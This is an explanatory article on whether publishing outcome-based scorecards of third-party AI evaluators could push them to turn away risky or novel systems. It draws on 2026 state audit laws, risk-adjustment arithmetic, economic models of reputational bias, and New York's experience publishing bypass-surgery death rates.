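# Can public scorecards of AI evaluators push them to avoid hard cases?

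## What is a public scorecard of AI evaluators, and does one exist?

A public scorecard of AI evaluators would be a published table that names each evaluator and scores it by what happened after it gave its verdicts. An AI evaluator is an outside organization that examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and reports or certifies the result. Some laws call these organizations auditors. Recent American bills also use "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an evaluator with a state license or designation.

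The idea has a precedent in medicine. Around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates after heart surgery, and critics soon objected that surgeons could improve their figures by turning away the patients most likely to die. An evaluator of AI systems could in principle turn away risky or unfamiliar systems for the same reason. How much that matters depends on what evaluators do, how much weight their approval carries and how they would be scored.

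### What evaluators do and what their approval means

An evaluator may run a system through test prompts, bring in specialists to attack it (red teaming), check the developer's safeguards, or read internal policies and interview the staff who are supposed to follow them. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of the American proposals by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, groups these practices together and warns that the methods are unsettled. Assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

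Under most current schemes, the developer picks and pays the evaluator. Companies could already choose to commission outside tests, as CIO Dive noted when California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026. California lets an evaluator take a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the verdict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a July hearing, reproduces a proposal from the AI developer Anthropic to use government money or a common pool instead, so that no evaluator depends on a single client for its income.

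Approval, in the broad sense, is any assessment result that a buyer, insurer or regulator can treat as grounds to go ahead. The weakest kind is a published opinion. In Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator reviews the developer's own risk report and, without giving a pass or fail, publishes a judgment on its rigor, on whether the company's redactions were appropriate, and on any key claim the evaluator disputes. A compliance finding is stronger, because the auditor states whether the company has followed a law or its own safety plan. Verification goes further: the evaluator certifies that a particular system meets a defined level of risk, and the company can advertise the certification. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored one of the California bills, describes a "gold standard" seal, to which a state might attach some protection from lawsuits. Approval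 could also become a condition of release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 for a regime modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a leading model that failed its tests.

The more weight an approval carries, the more harm an error can do. A false approval is the approval of a system that later causes harm of the kind the assessment was meant to prevent. A false refusal is a refusal to assess or approve a system that would have been acceptable. A false approval leads to an incident with a date, victims and an evaluator's name on the certificate, while a false refusal usually leaves no trace, because the system never goes into use with that evaluator's approval and nobody learns how it would have behaved. False approvals can also result from reasonable decisions. If an evaluator approves a hundred systems that each carry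 a one percent chance of serious harm, about one of them can be expected to cause it.

Some systems are much more likely than others to produce such errors. A hard case is a system with a high or poorly known chance of a bad outcome. Examples include a model that gives competent help with experiments on dangerous viruses, which is high-risk, and a new kind of agent (a program that takes actions on its own) with no track record, whose risk may be tiny but is unknown. A customer-service chatbot that runs on a familiar model and has answered the same questions for two years is among the easiest cases.

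### Declining, narrowing and withholding

Suppose a start-up has built an agent that adjusts insulin doses at home and asks an evaluator to verify it. An evaluator that worries about its score has three options short of full approval.

The evaluator can decline the job. It might plead a full calendar or a lack of medical expertise, leaving the start-up to find another evaluator or go without an assessment. The evaluator that declined then produces no report or reasoning for others to check.

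The evaluator can accept the job but narrow its scope. It might verify that the agent protects patients' data, leave the dosing unchecked, and still give the start-up a certificate. If the agent later gives a fatal overdose, the evaluator can correctly say that it never vouched for the doses. But a hospital buyer who saw only the certificate may have thought it covered them.

The evaluator can instead carry out the whole assessment and then withhold approval, perhaps until the start-up adds a limit on the dose. This takes real work and produces findings that the developer can act on or dispute.

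Each of these can be the right thing to do. An evaluator with no medical staff should decline, an accurately labeled narrow certificate is useful, and withholding approval from dangerous products is a large part of an evaluator's job. Case avoidance means declining a hard case to protect one's score rather than because declining is best for the people affected. Outsiders can't see the motive. A scorecard that counted only harms from approved systems would give a conscientious refusal the same credit as a self-protective one, and a narrow certificate the same credit as a broad one.

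### How close the law has come to judging evaluators by outcomes

Virginia came closest. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), in the version a Senate committee proposed on January 28, would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan naming the risks it meant to verify against. For each risk, it would propose its own definition of an acceptable level, metrics, target values and a procedure for monitoring systems after verification. The agency would grant a license for the risks where it found the plan adequate, and could limit the license to one segment of the market. Verification would be voluntary for developers.

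The bill gave five grounds on which the agency "shall revoke" a license. Four concern the evaluator: a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence from the AI industry, and methods that technology has made obsolete. The fifth concerns the outcome, and would have applied if a verified system caused the type of material harm that the IVO had set its acceptable level of risk to prevent.

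This rule is severe and odd, because an acceptable level of risk is normally above zero. A plan that the state had itself accepted could allow for occasional harm, yet the first such harm would be grounds for revocation. The clause contained no acceptable rate of harm and no allowance for difficulty. If each system had a one percent chance of causing harm, as in the earlier example, and the systems failed independently, an IVO that verified ten of them would have had roughly a 10 percent chance of triggering the clause. An IVO with identical judgment that verified a hundred would have had a 63 percent chance. The agency could let an IVO "cure" the problem before losing its license if the public interest so required. This might have softened the rule a great deal in practice, but the text does not specify how an organization could cure a harm that had already happened.

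The same bill would have produced some of the data needed for a scorecard. Each IVO would have filed an annual report listing the systems it had verified, and the state would have put a redacted version online. A journalist or an insurer could have matched those lists against reported incidents. Refusals would have been much harder to study, because the reports would have given assessment results only in aggregate and would not have had to list requests the IVO had turned down. A count of revocations would not have shown whether IVOs were narrowing their scope either, because each applicant chose which risks to put in its plan and therefore which harms could lead to revocation.

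None of this became law. On February 4, a substitute bill from the Virginia Senate's finance committee replaced the licensing scheme with a study. That version passed the House 84-14 and the Senate 40-0, according to Fathom (2026), which announced the governor's signature in April. The act, which appears in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. Among other matters, JCOTS must consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of AI risk are available.

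The report was due on November 1, 2026, but does not appear to have come out by early December. In August the Virginia General Assembly still listed it as pending, and the agenda for JCOTS's August 5 meeting did not include it (JCOTS 2026). JCOTS had scheduled its last meeting of the year for November 4. A licensing bill may still follow. In its late-October overview, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expected Virginia legislators to take one up in early 2027 if the study worked as intended.

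California took another route. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the final text, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. Those procedures must consider six things:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
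- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

All six items concern the evaluator's conduct, and none covers a later accident with a system it assessed. Under the fifth, an agency could reasonably treat a string of accidents as a sign of incompetence. But it would then have to find fault with the evaluator's conduct, whereas under Virginia's clause the harm alone was enough.

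The California bill moved away from outcomes before it passed. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version would have had the state judge an IVO applicant partly on whether it could verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. The final text requires only expertise in assessing risks and in identifying the metrics and methods used in the assessment. An IVO's annual report must cover its methods, funding, governance and changes to its application, but it need not list the systems the IVO assessed or anything that went wrong with them. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, but it makes an audit under an identified standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a clean audit may have some value in court.

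A companion law, AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits that the law covers. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and violating the act is grounds for removal. The violations that the digest describes concern independence, objectivity, integrity and the treatment of whistleblowers. Buyers will be able to use the registry to check whether someone is allowed to audit, but not to judge how well they do it.

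Illinois is the first state to require audits. From January 1, 2028, large developers of the most capable ("frontier") models must hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are documents describing how developers manage catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor does not judge whether a model is safe to release, so a later disaster would not by itself show that the audit was wrong.

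In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have a federal center license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one and undergo checks twice a year. The center could discipline an IVO for failing to comply with the act. It would publish audit findings only in aggregate, which would rule out comparison by name. By late summer, the consulting firm ML Strategies described the draft as stalled by opposition to its preemption of state laws.

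### Does anyone publish a scorecard now?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public ranking of AI evaluators by outcomes, official or private, nor an unranked list of their results. No law in force requires one. A scorecard would also contain little, because California has yet to write its criteria for IVOs and the first compulsory Illinois audits are more than a year away. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, also acknowledges that the market for independent assurance does not yet exist at scale. Any claim about how AI evaluators would respond to a scorecard is therefore an inference from other fields.

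### The case for keeping score

Supporters of outcome-based oversight argue that a buyer who sees only a certificate cannot tell whether the evaluator that issued it was careful or lenient. A regulator can inspect an evaluator's methods, but there is so little agreement on which methods work that an inspection mostly establishes that the evaluator did what it promised. Developers may also have reason to prefer a lenient evaluator. What happened to the approved systems is the only evidence that does not depend on trusting the evaluator's own account of its work.

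Fathom makes a version of this argument. Under its model, governments set the results they want and competing verifiers choose the technical criteria, because Fathom expects a fixed rulebook to go out of date too quickly. At the February workshop, panelists complained that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge only after hundreds of turns of conversation, and that tests cover the harms people already know how to measure. One speaker said, "Impact should be the only layer we care about." If evaluators write their own standards, someone has to check whether those standards work, and the record of later harm is an obvious place to look. This is probably the best defense of Virginia's fifth ground for revocation, though that provision was crude.

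IVOs will compete on rigor only if their customers can observe it and want it. Fathom predicts a "race to the top" among AI companies that want the seal, and in its account of the workshop it expects competition among IVOs to raise the quality of evaluations in the same way. But Fathom's outline does not include a league table, and it would revoke an IVO's license only for losing its independence from industry. A scorecard would provide the missing information about rigor, at least for customers, such as insurers and hospitals, that bear the cost when a bad system gets through.

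Others rely on reputation. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on Enron's accounts, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The example shows that reputation matters, but Andersen's clients and Enron's investors learned what they needed to know only after the money was gone. A running record of smaller failures might warn people earlier. Even the business groups that opposed compulsory audits in California wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. However, they had professional standards in mind and did not ask for published outcomes.

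All of this comes from advocates and interested parties, none of whom can yet point to results. Their reasoning holds if a bad record reflects bad judgment, but an evaluator can also have a bad record because it took hard cases.

### Risk adjustment

The standard remedy for that problem is risk adjustment, which corrects a score for case mix, the spread of easy and hard cases that a provider takes on. New York's formula for heart surgery is short:

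risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

The observed rate is the share of a surgeon's patients who died. The expected rate comes from a statistical model that the state fits to the records of all its heart surgery patients. The model gives each patient a probability of death based on age, heart function, other illnesses and similar factors. The average of these probabilities across a surgeon's patients is the death rate that an average surgeon in the state would have had with the same patients. Dividing the observed rate by the expected rate gives the observed-to-expected ratio, and a ratio above 1 means more deaths than predicted. Multiplying the ratio by the statewide rate gives a percentage that readers can compare with the state average, and doesn't change any surgeon's rank.

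Two hypothetical surgeons work in a state where 2 percent of patients die. The first operates on very sick people, and 4 percent of them die, compared with the 5 percent the model predicted. The second operates on healthier people, and 1.5 percent of them die, compared with the 1 percent the model predicted.

First surgeon: (4 / 5) × 2% = 1.6%

Second surgeon: (1.5 / 1) × 2% = 3%

The second surgeon looks far safer on the raw figures, but the first, who took sicker patients, looks safer after the figures are adjusted for how sick each surgeon's patients were.

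The same formula would work for AI evaluators if someone could supply the numbers. The observed rate would be the share of an evaluator's approved systems that later caused a serious incident, and the average across all evaluators would replace the statewide rate. The expected rate would need a model that predicts how often each kind of system causes such incidents, and nobody knows that for systems with no track record. Even with better data, the formula would correct only for differences among the systems an evaluator approved. Both the observed and expected rates would leave out systems the evaluator declined to assess or refused to approve.

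## Why would an evaluator judged on outcomes refuse hard cases?

An evaluator can improve its score in three ways. It can do better work, so that fewer of the systems it approves cause harm. It can change which systems it takes on. Or it can change what enters the record, for example by describing systems as riskier than they are so that the formula predicts more incidents, a practice known in medicine as upcoding. A subtler method is to keep a case out of the record. *Evaluating Skilled Experts* (Fong 2007) mentions that a surgeon can add a second procedure to a bypass operation, which removes the operation from the published figures. An AI evaluator might likewise certify a system under a heading that the scorecard does not cover.

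Better work takes money and time, and the evaluator can't be sure it will help. If it refuses a client, it loses a fee and perhaps some goodwill. The evaluator's choice will depend largely on how much each option affects its score.

### Fifty invented systems

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 50 developers approach an evaluator. Forty have ordinary systems, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a serious incident in the year after approval. The other ten have novel systems, each with a 10 percent chance. If the evaluator approves all 50, it can expect 40 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.8 incidents, a rate of 3.6 percent. If it turns the novel systems away, it can expect 0.8 incidents among 40 systems, a rate of 2.0 percent.

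Now suppose the evaluator keeps all 50 clients and works harder. It finds more flaws, the developers fix them, and every system's risk falls by a quarter. The rate would fall only to 2.7 percent, which still looks worse than the 2.0 percent it could reach just by changing its client list. To match that through better work alone, it would have to cut every risk by 44 percent.

| What the evaluator does | Expected incidents on its record | Its rate | Expected incidents from all 50 systems, if refused ones go into use anyway |
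|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all 50 | 1.8 | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| Takes all 50 and cuts every risk by a quarter | 1.35 | 2.7% | 1.35 |
| Refuses the 10 novel systems | 0.8 | 2.0% | 1.8 |

The last column assumes that the refused systems find another evaluator or do without one, and that this doesn't change how dangerous they are. Refusal then takes one expected incident off this evaluator's record without preventing it. If the refused systems never go into use, the total falls to 0.8, but the public loses any benefit from the ten systems, nine of which, on average, would have gone the year without an incident.

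An evaluator lowers its average risk whenever it drops a system riskier than that average, whether or not the system is novel. In practice, ordinary systems would also differ in risk, so once the novel ones were gone, the riskiest of the rest would be next, and the raw rate gives the evaluator no reason to stop until only its safest client is left. Fees give it a reason to keep more clients, but they also push it toward leniency when developers pay them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes this payment arrangement.

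### Refusals have no outcome to count

A scorecard can't tell the refusal of an acceptable system from the refusal of a disastrous one, because neither leaves an incident to count.

Computer scientists met the same gap when they tried to compare algorithms with human judges. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, describes it in bail decisions, where a judge has to release a defendant for the court to find out whether they return. If a judge jails someone who would have returned, that error never appears in the data.

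It is harder to tell whether a refusal was too cautious when developers need approval to release a system. The refusal keeps the system off the market, so no one sees whether it would have caused harm. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer may release the system anyway, and three years on the market without incident would suggest that the evaluator had been too cautious, but only to people who knew about the refusal.

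An expert can avoid being proved wrong by advising against action. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models an expert who cares only about looking able, and whose audience learns the truth more clearly when more people act on her advice. For example, if an analyst advises an investor against a start-up and it never gets funded, the investor never learns whether the advice was good. In the model, when people already expect a product to be poor, the expert may pan it even if she has private information that it is good. A bad review matches their expectations and keeps them from finding out otherwise. This harms new entrants, because people expect little of them.

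A strong reputation can make the bias toward bad reviews worse. The audience follows a respected expert more closely, so her bad review keeps more people from trying the product. Competing experts or user reviews can weaken the effect by giving the audience other evidence. The bias also depends on the audience being doubtful, so it applies less well to AI buyers, who are often enthusiastic about new systems. It applies better to a hospital or an insurer that already distrusts anything without a track record.

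### What risk adjustment would have to get right

Risk adjustment should remove this incentive, and with perfect predictions it removes most of it. Suppose the formula correctly assigns a 2 percent risk to each of 40 ordinary systems and 10 percent to each of 10 novel ones. An evaluator that takes all 50 has an average observed-to-expected ratio of 1.8 / 1.8 = 1. One that refuses the novel systems averages 0.8 / 0.8, which is also 1. If an evaluator's work cuts every risk by a quarter, its expected ratio falls to 0.75 with or without the novel systems, so the expected score depends only on the quality of the work.

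But there is little history for novel systems, so the formula can misjudge their risk. Suppose it puts that risk at 6 percent. It then predicts 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 incidents for the evaluator that takes everyone, whose ratio becomes 1.8 / 1.4 = 1.29. This evaluator now looks 29 percent worse than predicted because the formula underestimates the risk, while the one that refuses the novel systems still scores 1. Even this faulty adjustment is better than none, because an evaluator that takes all 50 systems and cuts every risk by a quarter scores 0.96, slightly better than one that only refuses the novel systems. An evaluator that does both scores 0.75. If the formula instead put the risk of novel systems at 15 percent, taking them would bring the ratio down to 0.78, and evaluators would compete for them.

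Even if the formula gets the average risk right for each category, an evaluator can improve its score by refusing the riskier cases within a category. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), an economic study of report cards on heart surgery, points out that doctors usually know more about a patient than even a detailed database. An evaluator that has looked at a system has the same advantage. Say the formula correctly gives novel systems an average risk of 10 percent, but the evaluator can see that five of the ten carry 4 percent and the other five 16 percent. If it takes only the safer five, it can expect 1.0 incident across all its cases where the formula predicts 1.3, for a ratio of 0.77, without having done better work than anyone else. Fong starts from the assumption that surgeons have this advantage. She grants that perfect adjustment would in theory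 end the incentive to select patients, but expects surgeons always to know more about a patient's risk than the scoring system does.

Weak providers have another reason to avoid hard cases, even when they have no information about risk beyond what the formula uses. Dranove and colleagues assume that skill matters most with sick patients, and cite evidence that these patients will travel farther and pay more for a good provider. A weak surgeon's results on healthy patients are nearly as good as anyone's, so a weak surgeon who treats only healthy patients is hard to identify. In the invented example, a weak evaluator might let through risks of 2.2 percent on ordinary systems and 15 percent on novel ones, against the predicted 2 and 10. Its ratio is 1.32 across all 50 systems but falls to 1.10 if it takes only the ordinary ones, a result a reader could easily attribute to chance.

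An evaluator may also refuse hard cases because it fears bad luck. Dranove and colleagues argue that a few unlucky deaths can send a provider to the bottom of the rankings and ruin its reputation, while equally good luck doesn't help it as much. A cautious provider will therefore avoid cases with unpredictable results even if the risk adjustment is right on average. If the 50 systems fail independently, the evaluator has a 16 percent chance of a year without incidents if it takes them all and a 45 percent chance if it refuses the ten novel ones, even with perfect risk adjustment.

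How much a clean year matters depends on what triggers the penalty. It would matter a great deal under a rule like Virginia's, which a single harm could trigger, but less to a reader who looks only at the ratio of actual to expected incidents. An evaluator with 0.8 expected incidents jumps to a ratio of 1.25 after one incident and 2.5 after two, whereas the evaluator with all 50 systems needs four incidents to pass 2. The smaller, easier caseload brings more clean years, but its ratio swings more, so an evaluator that feared a bad ratio more than a bad headline might prefer the larger caseload.

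### When turning a case away is right

Refusing the ten novel systems might still be the correct decision. If an incident would do $100 million of damage, a 10 percent chance of one is an expected loss of $10 million. If the system would bring only $3 million in benefits over the same period, an evaluator should withhold approval until somebody makes it safer. If it would bring $50 million, refusal costs the public more than approval does, even though one such system in ten will cause an incident.

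A refusal can also be right when another evaluator would do the job better. If a specialist could cut the risk of novel systems from 10 percent to 6, sending all ten to the specialist would reduce expected incidents across the whole group from 1.8 to 1.4. Dranove and colleagues count this kind of matching among the possible benefits of report cards, because the sickest patients gain most from the best surgeons. Fong builds it into her model, in which patients are better off when a bad surgeon avoids the risky ones. However, a scorecard of raw rates would make the specialist look three times as dangerous as the generalist, at 6 percent compared with 2.

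Referral also works only if another evaluator will take the case. According to LawAI, Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five IVOs. If all five worry about the same score, they may all turn down the same developer, leaving it with no approved evaluator.

Outsiders can't tell from a single refusal why an evaluator turned a case down, but they can check whether the overall mix of cases shifts once scoring begins. Dranove and colleagues add that anyone checking for this must count everyone who might have had surgery, not only those who did. If surgeons turn away very sick patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more of the patients who would once have had surgery die.

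### A model of AI regulators that cannot refuse

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), the formal work closest to AI evaluation, addresses the related question of how to pay private regulators so that they look hard for danger. It models a market in which AI firms must use a private regulator paid by the government. Each regulator chooses whether to be high-quality, which costs more but gives it a chance of detecting an unsafe firm, or low-quality, which gives it none. Firms see that choice before making their own, so a firm can develop its systems safely always, never, or only when its regulator is high-quality.

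The government can't observe quality directly, so it has to pay by results. Under a "bounty" scheme, it pays a regulator only for catching unsafe firms. Under a "vigilant" scheme, it pays every regulator and takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe firm. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), refers to auditors instead of regulators and notes that the government would have to monitor AI incidents to take money back.

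The main figures use the following values. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe firm 60 percent of the time. It earns a net profit of −1 before any government payment, against 0 for a low-quality one, and the payment is 1.2 per firm. Unsafe firms work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but run a 60 percent risk of disaster, and a regulator that catches one slows it to half the safe speed. The prize for finishing first is worth 100 per unit of development time, while safety measures cost 1. Put into the model's formulas, these values give the regulators the following payoffs:

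| What the firms do | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When firms are always unsafe, a high-quality regulator's payoff is −1 + 1.2 × 0.6 = −0.28 under the bounty and −1 + 1.2 × 0.6² = −0.57 under the vigilant scheme. The vigilant scheme squares the detection rate of 0.6, apparently because firms compete in pairs and the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both.

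Bova and colleagues then model 50 regulators and 50 firms that copy their more successful peers (with imitation strength set to 0.02), and calculate which strategies each group uses most in the long run. Under the bounty, regulators end up low-quality and firms unsafe. When a regulator invests in detection, the firms it watches start to behave safely, so it has no violations to catch and no income. With these numbers, the bounty doesn't cover the cost of high quality even when every firm is unsafe, but Bova et al. report that spending more on the bounty doesn't reduce risk either.

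The vigilant scheme does better. When firms behave safely only under a high-quality regulator, high-quality regulators earn 0.2 and low-quality ones earn nothing. This works only if the payment exceeds 1, the extra cost of being high-quality. Many regulators then become high-quality, but not all. If firms drift into always being safe, a regulator can save money by no longer checking them, and unsafe firms eventually come back.

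An outcome scorecard resembles the vigilant scheme, since it penalizes evaluators for the dangers they miss. But the model can't show whether such a penalty leads to case avoidance, because it matches regulators with firms and gives them no way to refuse. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the question of whether regulators would take part at all, and they doubt that this simplification would hold in practice. In the model, a regulator that stays out of the market earns 0. A high-quality regulator earns 0.2 from a firm that is safe or becomes safe under its oversight, and loses 0.57 on one that stays unsafe whatever the regulator does. The payoff table therefore suggests that, given a choice, a high-quality regulator would turn away the firms that most need it, though Bova and colleagues did not test this.

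They also warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives high marks for catching unsafe firms. A scorecard that counted the flaws each evaluator found would do this, and evaluators might exaggerate their findings.

### Experts who choose their cases

Other economic models do let the expert decline a risk. In *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025), an adviser privately receives a signal of whether a risky option will succeed, then recommends either that option or a safe one. The public sees whether risky advice succeeds or fails, but safe advice leads to the same result whether or not the risky option would have succeeded. The adviser cares how able the public will think she is, and recommends the risky option only when her signal passes some cutoff.

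The cutoff is lower when the adviser's signals are more informative and when success was more likely to begin with. Tests are less informative about a novel AI system, and its odds of trouble are higher or unknown. The model therefore implies that an evaluator may reject such a system after test results that would have been good enough for a familiar one. Some of this caution can be sensible, but it becomes excessive when concern for reputation raises the cutoff further. That happens to advisers of high standing if a failure would change opinion of them more than a success would. Under the same condition, better-regarded advisers recommend risk less often, but are right more often when they do. Without that condition, the effect can vanish or reverse. Lukyanov and colleagues also find that a bonus paid only when risky advice succeeds lowers the cutoff.

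Concern for reputation can do even more damage by shutting a market down. Fong recounts a model by Ely and Välimäki (2003) in which car owners cannot tell whether they need a tune-up or a new engine, and dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. An honest mechanic who replaces an engine therefore looks dishonest, even when the car needs a new one. The mechanic can protect his reputation by doing only tune-ups, but customers who foresee this may stop coming. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) extends the idea to advisers who lack expertise rather than honesty. Their concern for reputation never helps the customer and, if strong enough, can also shut the market down. Because AI testing methods are still unsettled, some evaluators may well be in the same position as these advisers.

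Fong asks which scoring rule is best when experts can secretly choose their cases. In her model, surgeons are either good or bad and know which they are. They can improve their measured results by avoiding risky patients, though doing so has some downside for them. Bad surgeons gain more from this than good ones, and avoidance by good surgeons harms patients. A regulator wants to do the best for patients over time but sees only noisy results. The regulator can commit in advance to a rule for revoking licenses, and no payments are involved.

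The best rule for good surgeons reduces a surgeon's history to a single running score. A surgeon whose score falls to the bottom loses their license, and one whose score reaches the top gets tenure, after which results no longer count. In between, a surgeon with a low score is in what Fong calls the "hot seat", where each new result moves the score a lot. A surgeon with a higher score gets the "benefit of the doubt", and results move the score less. Surgeons in the hot seat avoid risky patients, but they stop avoiding them once they leave it.

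Fong assumes that good surgeons care only about patients, yet these surgeons still turn away risky patients when their own scores are low. A good surgeon who loses their license can't help anyone, so it can be worth turning some patients away now to treat many more later. An AI evaluator could reason the same way. It might believe that a novel medical system deserves a careful assessment and still decline it after a bad year, because one more incident could put a conscientious evaluator out of business and leave the field to careless ones.

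The regulator can't see which surgeons are good, and even the best rule recovers only part of what patients lose as a result. In Fong's basic numerical example, where half the surgeons are good, the rule closes 42 percent of the gap between having no evaluation and having a regulator who knows everything. The figure rises to 64 percent when good and bad surgeons' results are easier to tell apart. It drops to about 22 percent when avoiding patients is hard for bad surgeons and easy for good ones. The inputs are made up, so these figures mainly show how much the benefit depends on the circumstances.

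Fong does not settle whether scores should be public, which would require a model of how patients respond to them. But she proves that the regulator can achieve the best result while telling patients nothing until a surgeon loses the license. A public scorecard gives up that discretion because clients can leave as soon as a score dips. An evaluator may therefore be penalized long before a regulator would have acted, and a single bad year can put its business at risk.

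## Did New York's bypass surgeons turn away high-risk patients?

In a 1997 survey of New York's heart surgeons, 62 percent of those who replied said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, mainly because the state published their death rates. Researchers still disagree about how many patients missed an operation as a result and how much harm this did, partly because the state's registry included only the patients surgeons operated on.

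### How surgeons' names became public

New York's health commissioner, David Axelrod, was concerned about high death rates after bypass surgery at some of the state's hospitals. Officials could not tell from the raw rates whether those hospitals gave poor care or took sicker patients, so they built a clinical registry, the Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, according to *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017), a review written mainly by heart surgeons. The registry began in 1989, guided by a Cardiac Advisory Committee of practicing surgeons, cardiologists and other professionals, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. Hospitals reported each bypass patient's risk factors and whether the patient survived.

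In 1990, the health department published each hospital's number of bypass operations for 1989 and its crude, expected and risk-adjusted death rates. It first gave the figures to the *New York Times* with numbers in place of the hospitals' names, and named the hospitals the next day, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*.

The department did not want to name surgeons because most did too few operations in a year for their death rates to be stable, and readers could easily mistake bad luck for bad surgery, according to *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996). The newspaper *Newsday* sued for the surgeons' figures under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The department fought the case and lost, and *Newsday* published the results in December 1991.

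Doctors were furious, and the advisory committee voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals submit their data in a form that hid surgeons' identities. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed in 1992 that the state would combine three years of results and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 bypass operations at a single hospital in that time.

At New York's late-1990s death rate of about 2.2 percent, a surgeon with 200 patients would expect only four or five deaths. One more would raise the surgeon's raw rate by half a percentage point, nearly a quarter of the state average. A surgeon near the threshold therefore had good reason to think hard about a single dangerous case.

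Scoring individual surgeons also changed their incentives. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One*, points out that when only hospitals have scores, surgeons in the same hospital have a reason to divide patients in whatever way gives the best overall result. Once surgeons have their own scores, they may prefer to avoid risky patients altogether.

It is less clear that hospitals with bad scores lost patients. Hospitals with death rates significantly above the state average treated 8.7 percent of New York's bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5 percent in 1993. The share at hospitals with significantly low rates rose only from 15.7 to 17.0 percent. Chassin and colleagues conclude that patients did not move away from hospitals with high death rates or toward those with low ones. But Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), with data for 1991 through 1999, found that poorly rated hospitals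 did lose patients, and that those patients were relatively healthy. Surgeons may also dread a bad score in the newspaper even if they don't lose patients.

### What the surgeons said

Burack and colleagues (1999), in *Public reporting of surgical mortality*, mailed an anonymous survey to all 150 heart surgeons in New York, and 104 replied. Of those, 62 percent, or about 64 surgeons, reported refusing a high-risk patient. Even if none of the other 46 had refused anyone, that would be 43 percent of the state's heart surgeons.

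However, 70 percent of the respondents said that public reporting had not changed their practice. If both percentages cover all 104 surgeons, at least 32 percent gave both answers. They may not have considered one or two refusals a year a change in practice.

The survey counted surgeons rather than patients, so the headline figure can make refusals seem more common than they were. New York's surgeons did somewhat under 20,000 bypass operations a year in the late 1990s. If each of the 64 surgeons had refused one patient, that would be about one refusal for every 300 operations. Refusals would be a larger share of high-risk patients, perhaps 5 percent, judging by the 1,391 patients with a predicted risk of death above 7.5 percent who had bypass surgery in New York in 1992. The number of refusals is probably higher than 64, because Shahian and colleagues report that many of these surgeons had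 refused more than one patient. But some of the refused patients presumably found another surgeon.

To separate the effect of publication from ordinary caution, Burack and colleagues also asked surgeons about ascending aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery where it leaves the heart. Surgery for it is dangerous, but the state did not publish the results. The surgeons were significantly more likely to decline to operate on high-risk bypass patients than on high-risk dissection patients. This is consistent with surgeons avoiding cases that could worsen their published results. But a dissection of this kind usually kills quickly without surgery, while many bypass patients can live for some time on drugs or have another procedure, so surgeons would have had reason to treat the two groups differently even if the state had published nothing.

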